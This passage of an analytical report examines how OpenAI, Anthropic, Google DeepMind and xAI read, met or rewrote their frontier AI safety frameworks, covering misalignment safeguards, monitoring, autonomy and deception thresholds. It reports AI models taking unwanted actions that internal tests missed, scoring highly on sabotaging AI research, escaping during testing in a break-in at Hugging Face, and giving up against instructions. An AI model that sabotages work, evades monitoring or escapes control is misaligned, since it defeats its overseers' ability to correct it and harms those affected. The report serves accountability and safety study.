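2. The safeguards are "risk-specific", so each of them answers a risk in the middle column.
3. The only risk there that involves a misaligned model arises in conjunction with long-range autonomy.
4. A model without that autonomy does not pose the risk, so OpenAI has nothing to guard against.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework. Elsewhere in it, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could arise in a given deployment, and then addressing those. If a model cannot act alone for long, it has no plausible way to evade its controls and sabotage the company.

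But the rest of the document fits The Midas Project's reading better. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", but none about autonomy. A second table covers long-range autonomy directly. There, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report for a model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, including biology. If the cybersecurity clause also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that entry beyond naming a standard and mentioning internal use.

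The appendix that the clause cites is even harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists the claims the company can use to show that its protections against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The framework therefore already includes the argument that a model cannot act alone, but as part of the safeguards case, after the duty has begun. On OpenAI's reading, the clause would apply only to models that have the autonomy, so no model it covers could use that claim.

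In practice, the two readings therefore differ on the burden of proof. On The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied without building any new safeguard if it had shown with proper tests that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, it was enough that nobody had shown that the model could act autonomously.

### Whether the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and that it relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had named long-range autonomy as a capability to study.

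The other evidence in the system card is mixed. In Irregular's tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. But a US government testing centre found that it was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have assumed the model had autonomy until tests ruled it out, as it had done for hacking. The framework does not require this for autonomy, but OpenAI's definitions make it hard to be cautious about hacking and confident about autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. One of the two ways a model can be High in cybersecurity is by automating attacks from start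 to finish, which OpenAI said it could not rule out. A model that can do this can probably do most of what long-range autonomy requires.

Apollo Research scored GPT-5.3-Codex at 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made in its defence. However, Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide sabotage from real monitoring.

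Under OpenAI's reading, compliance depends on a fact that OpenAI could not reliably measure, so that reading does not settle the case in OpenAI's favour.

### How to read an ambiguous rule

When a contract term is unclear, courts may read it against the party that wrote it. The reasons for doing so apply well here. OpenAI chose the words alone, gains from a loose reading, and could easily have made them clearer. It also had reason to expect that the clause would soon matter, since it wrote in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future".

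The drawback is that companies that expect critics to hold every unclear phrase against them will promise less or make vaguer promises. Mowshowitz, who thought OpenAI had broken the law, conceded that the law was punishing it for having good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. Courts also tend to read unclear penal laws in favour of the accused, because people deserve fair warning of what the state forbids. That reason is weaker here because OpenAI wrote the rule itself.

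One reason to accept the drafter's stated intent is that the drafter knows what it intended. The intent OpenAI describes is also sensible as a policy, because a model that cannot act alone is less dangerous inside the company. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's recollection, and OpenAI reported it when the other meaning would have restricted its use of a new model. A draft or meeting record from 2025 would have been much stronger evidence, and the note in the system card does not cite one.

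Comments made before the dispute are better evidence than either side's later position, because nobody knew yet whom they would help. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, commented on the text the day it came out and described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This was one reader's aside, so it is weak evidence, but it fits The Midas Project's reading. If OpenAI's reading were right, the real trigger would be autonomy, and cybersecurity would hardly differ from the other categories.

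A fair reader should start with the whole text and earlier statements, give weight to the drafter's intent where dated records support it, and read the rule against the drafter only if real doubt remains. Someone deciding on a fine might reasonably ask for a clearer breach than someone judging whether a company kept its word. Read this way, the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI did not meet it. OpenAI can point to wording in its defence, which makes this look like bending the rule, but "breach" is more accurate because the defence fails on the text, without any need to read the rule against the drafter. The breach was quite possibly an honest one, and a record from 2025 setting out OpenAI's meaning would reduce it to a drafting error.

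### Repair or change

OpenAI presented its note as an explanation of what the rule had meant all along, and promised to make the meaning "more explicit" in future versions. There are good reasons to let companies fix the wording of their rules this way. Nobody drafts perfectly, and OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, publicly, on the day of release. If critics treat every such note as an admission of wrongdoing, companies will stop writing them.

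The argument for calling the note an amendment is that it reversed the result in the case that prompted it. The most natural reading of the published wording would have required the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the note removed that requirement. The note also came without the formalities of an amendment. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, but OpenAI put the new meaning in a report on a single model and left the framework unchanged. The rewrite was still unfinished in mid-August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), so wording that OpenAI itself considered ambiguous had stood for six more months.

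OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by following the stricter reading for GPT-5.3-Codex and rewriting the clause for later models. The stricter reading would have required it to restrict internal use until it had better monitoring or a real test of autonomy. The new wording was a change to the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex. For later models, it matters little whether people call it a repair or a change, as long as OpenAI publishes it before relying on it.

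### What came of the complaint

Even on OpenAI's reading, the clause should apply once a High model has long-range autonomy. On 20 July OpenAI described an internal model designed to work autonomously "for very long periods of time". During limited, monitored use, the model had taken unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored access. When OpenAI replayed tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those still missed to be of low severity. Keeping use limited until safeguards improve is consistent with the clause on either reading, but here OpenAI improved them only after the model had misbehaved.

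The break-in at Hugging Face the same month revived the February complaint. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, who argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. In its statement to Nolan, OpenAI promised a technical report and did not address the clause. Johnston's point is a strong argument against OpenAI's February defence, but it does not prove a second breach, because OpenAI was testing the models when they escaped and the framework does not make clear whether a large test counts as "large-scale internal deployment".

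Gallagher pointed out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. California's Attorney General could have acted afterwards, but in February the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law instead of SB 53. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", a claim close to the one The Midas Project had made nine months earlier about a different model. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke OpenAI's framework.

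## Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025: a required safeguard changed days before release

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic formally amended its safety framework to narrow the protection against theft that it required for its most dangerous models. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that protection. Nine months after Anthropic's amendment, OpenAI reinterpreted a rule of its own in a report on GPT-5.3-Codex without amending its framework.

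### The rule for a model near the weapons threshold

Anthropic's framework groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one below. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that reached it needed both standards. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic measures this help against what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

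After testing a model, Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant moving to ASL-3 and checking that the model did not need ASL-4. These duties applied to storing a model as well as releasing it.

If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready and interim measures could not give the same assurance, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the gap was in security. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

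### Activation without a determination

Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). It had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them, but explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and was still evaluating the model.

The evidence in that report is qualitative. Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour was also more concerning when experts probed it for dangerous help, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

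The report gives no scores for these comparisons, so it does not show how close Claude Opus 4 came. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was blunter in an interview with TIME. He said Anthropic's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, according to Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

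Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5–10% that its policy expected. To prevent misuse, it ran separate language models that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. It also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Testers found a small number of potentially effective ones, and Anthropic identified fixes.

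In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic says it must apply the higher level whenever it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Later in the announcement, it presents its decision as proactive and says its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution", which understates the rule. Anthropic may have chosen to begin preparing early, but the policy required ASL-3 once the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

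### Whether acting as if the threshold were met is enough

A developer can fully honour a trigger by acting as if a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's policy required this when the company was uncertain. Anthropic would have had to apply the same safeguards if it had found that Claude Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold. The policy also removes the incentive to delay a finding, because uncertainty brings the same duties as proof. Under OpenAI's position on GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, a lack of evidence about autonomy excused the company from a safeguard. For Astra, the phrase "cannot rule out" left room for argument about when the halt began.

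But the developer has to take on everything that a real finding would require. Anthropic mostly did so, applying both standards and determining that the model did not need ASL-4. One gap was that the models that screened requests and answers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For those three, Anthropic relied more heavily on other defences, such as training the model to refuse.

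Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the provisional protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. Its policy was stricter, allowing ASL-2 only for a model sufficiently far below the threshold. If Claude Opus 4 had turned out to be just short of the threshold, removing the protections would have broken the policy even though the announcement allowed it.

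### What changed on 14 May

The amendment changed one footnote in the security standard. The footnote was attached to "internal employees" in a list of the attackers Anthropic had to defend against. The old text is in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | Version 2.1, in force from 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic must mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
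| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of a sophisticated insider | No definition | Anyone with standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or who "can request time-limited access" |
| Overall aim | To be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | The same |

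Under the old text, an insider was out of scope only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new text excluded every insider compromised by a state, and every insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access to those systems rather than skill, so a careless employee with standing access is "sophisticated" and an expert hacker on the staff with no route to them is "basic". The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to guard against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

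Criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and untargeted state attacks stayed in scope. The standard had already narrowed before 2025. Anthropic (2023) had aimed to ensure that even states could not steal the weights "without significant expense", but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) excluded state programmes that specifically target the company.

The importance of the 2025 change depends on how many people it covered. Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" but gave no figure. It also did not explain which systems count as processing weights. On a broad reading, they could include tools that much of the technical staff use every day. Under the policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to resolve unintended ambiguities.

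### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' suspicion

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog at the end of the new version. The weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It therefore concluded that the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. The security standard also applied to a threshold for automating AI research, where Anthropic thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI inside the company. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" in its public log of updates.

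The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete. A would-be terrorist with a science degree is much more likely to find a jailbreak online than an accomplice at Anthropic. However, Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but cannot recall a stolen copy of the model, which might spread well beyond the thief. Its activation report warned that theft could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its concerns about weapons. Criminals and corporate spies, who remained in scope, can also hijack the account of an employee with access, so Anthropic still had to defend against that.

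The argument about AI research is harder to accept. Anthropic's policy requires the security standard for that threshold, and the standard is meant to stop theft. If theft matters little there, it is unclear why the requirement exists.

Critics suspected a simpler explanation, that Anthropic could not meet the old standard in time and lowered it to match what it had ready. The timing supports this suspicion, and Anthropic's announcement supports it slightly, because it listed protection against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things the company would continue to improve. Lovely, replying to a comment on the Obsolete article, called the security change a more significant retreat than the one the article was about.

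But Anthropic had also introduced controls aimed at the insiders it had just excluded from the requirement. Any employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expired. Anthropic may still have been well protected against these insiders, though the amendment no longer required it to be. It did not say in the changelog or the activation report whether its controls would have met the old wording.

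The timing is also a problem because the duty to secure the model probably began before 14 May, while version 2.1 was in force. That duty began when Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, and Anthropic did not say when it reached that conclusion. But it had resolved after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to prepare ASL-3 for its next top model, and the eight days between 14 May and the release were a short time in which to assess a model, rule out ASL-4 and approve a full set of safeguards.

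If it did, Anthropic complied only if its controls met the older wording or it had approved adequate interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Otherwise it was in breach until the amendment took effect. The public evidence does not show whether it complied.

Anthropic sometimes reports its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and said its new policy addressed this by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It reported no lapse alongside the 2025 amendment. In 2024 Anthropic showed some candour, but also a readiness to respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

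### The promise to define the next level first

The Obsolete article was about an older promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 "before we first train ASL-3 models", by describing the dangerous abilities that call for it and designing tests for their warning signs. This would stop the company from setting the ASL-4 threshold when it already had a model close to it.

Anthropic weakened the promise in stages:

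- In October 2024 it promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 and to assess a model against them before deployment. The original deadline had been before further training. The changelog did not mention the difference.
- In March 2025 it published two higher thresholds, one for helping state weapons programmes and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. It also dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, on the ground that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In its place Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.
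- In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 after ruling out the need for ASL-4, but had not yet set out what the ASL-4 safeguards would be.

Anthropic recorded the March decision in the policy's changelog but left it out of the summary on its public updates page. When Lovely asked about the promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. That fits poorly with the changelog, where the March 2025 decision "not to maintain" the commitment suggests it was still in force until then. After Lovely published, Anthropic added that its current policy defined thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but replied that the promised tests for warning signs were still missing.

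The promise had to be met once a model triggered the tests for ASL-3, which Anthropic had designed to trigger somewhat below the real threshold. One reader of the article wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, since it was only treating Claude Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3, but the original wording makes that defence weak.

Anthropic kept part of the promise and dropped the rest in an amendment 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4. The part it kept was valuable because the model could be judged against a published threshold for more dangerous weapons work. But without tests fixed in advance, the company could decide what evidence would count after seeing how the model performed.

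### Whether meeting a freshly amended standard is compliance

Anthropic's policy allows amendments if the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to hold the company to its mission). The spokesperson cited this procedure to reject the idea that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself.

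On that view, Claude Opus 4's release complied with the security standard if Anthropic's controls met version 2.2, and no public evidence shows otherwise. A rule still counts as a rule when its author can amend it, and a company should correct its standard if it learns that the standard guards against the wrong people.

But meeting the new standard is poor evidence that Anthropic kept its earlier promise. Version 2.1 had told people how well Anthropic would protect a model like Claude Opus 4, and the company reduced that protection just before releasing one. A fairer test of whether it honoured the trigger is the standard in force when it first could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

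Anthropic honoured the deployment trigger, though there is some doubt about weapons other than biological ones. Whatever its motive, it bent the security rule by using its power to amend it, but only mildly, because the change was public and fairly narrow. If its controls fell short of version 2.1, Anthropic already had a better option in its own policy. It could have approved interim measures, shared the plan with the board and the Trust, and left the standard unchanged until after the release.

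## Google DeepMind's Gemini alerts and xAI's numeric limit: when is the condition met?

Google DeepMind has experts weigh many tests together to decide whether a trigger's condition is met. In 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, instead tied release to a single score on a public test.

### What Google must do at each level

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum capability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm by a route the company has studied. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also introduces "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

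Each critical level has an alert threshold below it. An alert means that a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google can base an alert on test results, expert opinion or other information, so even an alert doesn't require a numeric cutoff.

| Stage in version 3.1 | What Google must do | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| No level reached | Nothing more | Nothing |
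| Alert threshold | Assess how close the model is to the critical level and carry out a response plan | Nothing |
| Tracked level | Add proportionate safeguards and assess the remaining risk | Outside release and, for the tracked level on stealth, high-risk internal use |
| Critical level for misuse | The same, plus a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and adequate security for the weights | Outside release |
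| Critical level for AI research | The same as for misuse | Outside release and high-risk internal use |

Once a model reaches a tracked or critical level, the framework requires Google to withhold it from outside release until "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". But Google makes that determination itself, and it may treat the existence of equally capable, less protected rival models as a reason to find the risk acceptable.

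The framework's rules on accepting risk do not require Google to stop training any model. The closest they come is a security condition, under which a model at a critical level is acceptable for "further development" if its weights have the recommended protection or Google otherwise judges the protection adequate. Read strictly, this condition would stop development when security is poor, though Google could lift the stop by changing its assessment. The 2024 version at least mentioned putting development on hold, while allowing alternatives.

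An alert does not by itself make Google pause development or withhold a model. If Google thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". The option is sensible because an alert that comes far too early isn't useful, but it also lets Google change a threshold it finds inconvenient.

### The alerts of 2025

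Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first of these alerts, for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the response plan, which was to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. No model reached the critical level in the extra tests.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, followed on 1 August 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it remained above the alert threshold for cyber and also reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its hacking results were as follows.

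| Challenges solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into simulated servers without help | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills for attacks, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, because it still struggled with the hard challenges, which Google considered closest to real attacks. Under the definition then in force, a model reached that level if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Neither set of challenges measures cost. Google also acknowledged that the first set cannot rule out the critical level, because a model might help human attackers with stages that the challenges leave out. Google used the second set as a stand-in and had security experts review the results.

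The conclusion may well be right, since interim results from outside testers also showed hacking ability similar to that of earlier models. But Google does not state in the model card what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion, so readers can follow its reasoning but not check it.

The weapons finding depended even more on judgement. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test Google reported, but those tests cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Google therefore asked eight internal and seven external experts to probe the model as an attacker with few resources would. They estimated that, compared with searching the web, it gave substantial help with some stages. It did not reliably get past all the main obstacles, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

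Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold and that it needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. It launched the model without waiting for that study. However, its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed a safety case before launch, and its security matched what the framework required at the critical level. The safeguards included blocking dangerous answers, reviewing usage after the fact and disabling abusive accounts.

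Although the question was still open, Google applied the protections that a positive finding would have called for, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. On the public evidence, Google honoured its release condition. The main reservation is that the safety case was internal and some of the outside testing was unfinished at launch.

### Gemini 3, Gemini 4 and the moving levels

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' documents. By then successive models had been above the alert threshold for about eight months. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google had set the alert cautiously or the models were approaching a critical level too loosely defined for anyone to say when they had reached it.

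The levels also changed in the meantime. In September 2025, version 3.0 changed the test for the cyber level from a tenfold cut in cost to whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 keeps the new test, which is closer to what people worry about but harder to measure.

Google also made a less visible change to its rules for models that might escape human control. In 2025 it had a critical level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it could not rule out their "significantly undermining human control". It now uses almost the same words to define a tracked level, which requires periodic risk assessments but not the safety case that goes with a critical level. Deep Think, which solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth, was below the level under either name. If a later model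 reaches it, Google could have less to prove before release than under the 2025 rules.

The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the update an improvement overall, particularly the tracked levels and a stricter security standard. The tracked level does seem to be an improvement for weapons, because it adds duties below the critical level. The analysis also objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability, and noted that v3.1 was the only version Google published without a press release.

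Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported on 30 September that Google's next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, went to cybersecurity defenders first. This does not show that Argon had reached the critical cyber level, since Google can restrict a release for other reasons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it while people stayed involved. The framework lets Google use evidence about its own pace of research in this assessment, much as Anthropic has used a survey of its staff. Such evidence may be better than any benchmark, but only the company can collect it.

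Gemini 4 Carbon became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Thirteen days later, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, included Argon but not Carbon. This does not prove that Google skipped an assessment. If Carbon counts as a later version of Argon, it needs a new full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for release. Google again makes that judgement, and the list gave outsiders no information about Carbon with which to check it.

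### xAI's limit of one lie in two

xAI took longer than planned to produce a framework. The draft that xAI (2025) published in February 2025 covered only future models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. The Risk Management Framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, six months after the draft.

xAI's release limit uses MASK, a public set of questions that tests whether a model's answers match its beliefs when it has a reason to lie. xAI would accept the risk of deploying a model with "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", according to the framework as quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. xAI also planned to add limits based on other benchmarks.

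In form this is a better condition than Google's. No committee has to find that a model is dangerous, and anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat the test. A score of 0.5 or more would mean that xAI should not deploy. (Even so, xAI introduced its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which leaves some room.)

xAI's limit is lenient, since a model that lied in answer to 499 questions out of 1,000 would pass. The limit also could not have delayed Grok 4's launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, and customers were already using the model by then. xAI could also have measured Grok 4 before choosing the limit. If it did, the limit was not a real test of Grok 4, though it could still constrain later models.

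A developer can also improve the score without making the model much safer, and it need not cheat to do so.

- It can change the questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports on "a modified version" of MASK. The changes may have been improvements, but a limit set on one test has no definite meaning on another.
- It can change the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) found that adding a short policy on refusals there greatly reduced answers to harmful requests. An instruction to be honest might do the same for lying, and a business that writes its own instructions could leave it out.
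- It can train against the behaviour. For Grok 4.20, xAI used another language model to judge how bad a response was and lowered the reward accordingly. That is a reasonable way to make a model more honest. But if the training situations resemble the test, the score will improve more than the honesty does.

The LessWrong essay's more basic objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. This is slightly overstated, because a model that lies readily to users may also lie to the people overseeing it, and xAI lists deception among the tendencies that could cause catastrophic harm. But an average over many questions is a poor guide to rare, serious deception. A model could answer every test question truthfully and still lie about an act of sabotage, and another could fail the test through harmless bluffing.

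The limit was meant to address loss of control, one of the two kinds of risk in the August framework. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) still concentrated on loss of control and malicious use. By 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) was describing its particular focus as malicious use and "safeguard circumvention", such as jailbreaks. This change does not remove the limit on lying, and xAI was still measuring deception in April, but it shifts attention away from the risk the limit was meant to address.

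### Judgement or a fixed score

In the Deep Think case, judgement made Google more cautious than a fixed pass mark might have. The multiple-choice results could not show whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and Google gave the experts' assessment and the model's general capabilities as the main reason for the alert.

On hacking, Google's judgement went the other way. Deep Think solved every medium challenge in one set, but Google pointed to the hard ones the model had failed. That was fair in August 2025. The risk is that a company can repeat the argument with each new model, because there will nearly always be some harder task it fails, without ever having to say that the evidence has become too strong.

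Scores also depend on how the test is run. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any one of several attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Google allowed Deep Think 10 attempts at the hard server challenges and 50 at the hard skills challenges. It had also made a few of the skills challenges more realistic since its previous report, which made them harder and lowered older models' scores. A limit of, say, 30 solved challenges would have become looser even though the number stayed the same. To set a consistent limit, a numeric trigger has to specify the version of the test, the number of attempts, the model's instructions and tools, and whether its safeguards are on.

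With all that fixed, passing a loose limit like xAI's still shows very little, but a developer that released a model after failing it would have almost no defence.

The two methods would work better together if a score set in advance started the duty and expert judgement could end it. Google already has alert thresholds, so it could promise to treat any model above one as having reached the critical level until it publishes its reasons for thinking otherwise. Its experts could still overrule a misleading test, but they would have to do so publicly, and the safeguards would stay on while they decided. Google came close to this when it added safeguards against Deep Think's weapons risks while leaving open whether the model had reached the critical level.

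## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, 2025 to 2026: rereading results, then rewriting the rule

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety framework for automating AI research. Under the policy it followed until February, it would probably have had to put much stronger safeguards in place or stop training more capable models. By November the policy no longer required this. Over the previous year Anthropic had repeatedly concluded, on increasingly uncertain evidence, that its models fell short of the threshold, and had rewritten both the threshold and what it promised to do on meeting it.

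### Five wordings of one threshold

Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 because it was concerned that AI able to speed up AI research could bring on all the other dangers faster than the company could test for them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), read alongside the earlier texts, shows that the threshold has been reworded four times since then.

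| Version | In force from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development, by automating entry-level research or by dramatically speeding up progress |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Two separate levels. The lower is fully automating entry-level AI research. The higher is "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
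| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | 2 April 2026 | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress at double the rate expected without AI's help |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much |

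Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' progress in one, a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

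Anthropic described the April change as a clarification, since readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubled productivity, which would have been much easier to reach. The change also replaced a fixed baseline, the progress of 2018 to 2024, with an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. Nobody can observe that rate, whereas outsiders can at least argue about the old baseline from public data.

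The July change narrowed the test further. Suppose progress ran at ninefold a year before AI helped much and is still ninefold with AI's help, but would have slowed to threefold without it. Under version 3.1, this counts as a doubling, because a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains. Under version 3.4 it does not, because the company must also double its earlier ninefold pace. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace suggests AI's help is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. This is a sensible account of the danger, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of the work at Anthropic while the company is still far from the threshold.

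### Ruling the threshold out for Claude

Under versions 2.1 and 2.2, reaching the lower level did not by itself require a pause. Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, which it had narrowed in May 2025. It also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

The more demanding rule, which had applied to Claude Opus 4, required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from it.

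Tests gradually stopped providing that assurance. Anthropic acknowledged when it released Claude Opus 4.5, and again with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that confidently ruling out the lower level was becoming "increasingly difficult". Doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like", based partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff.

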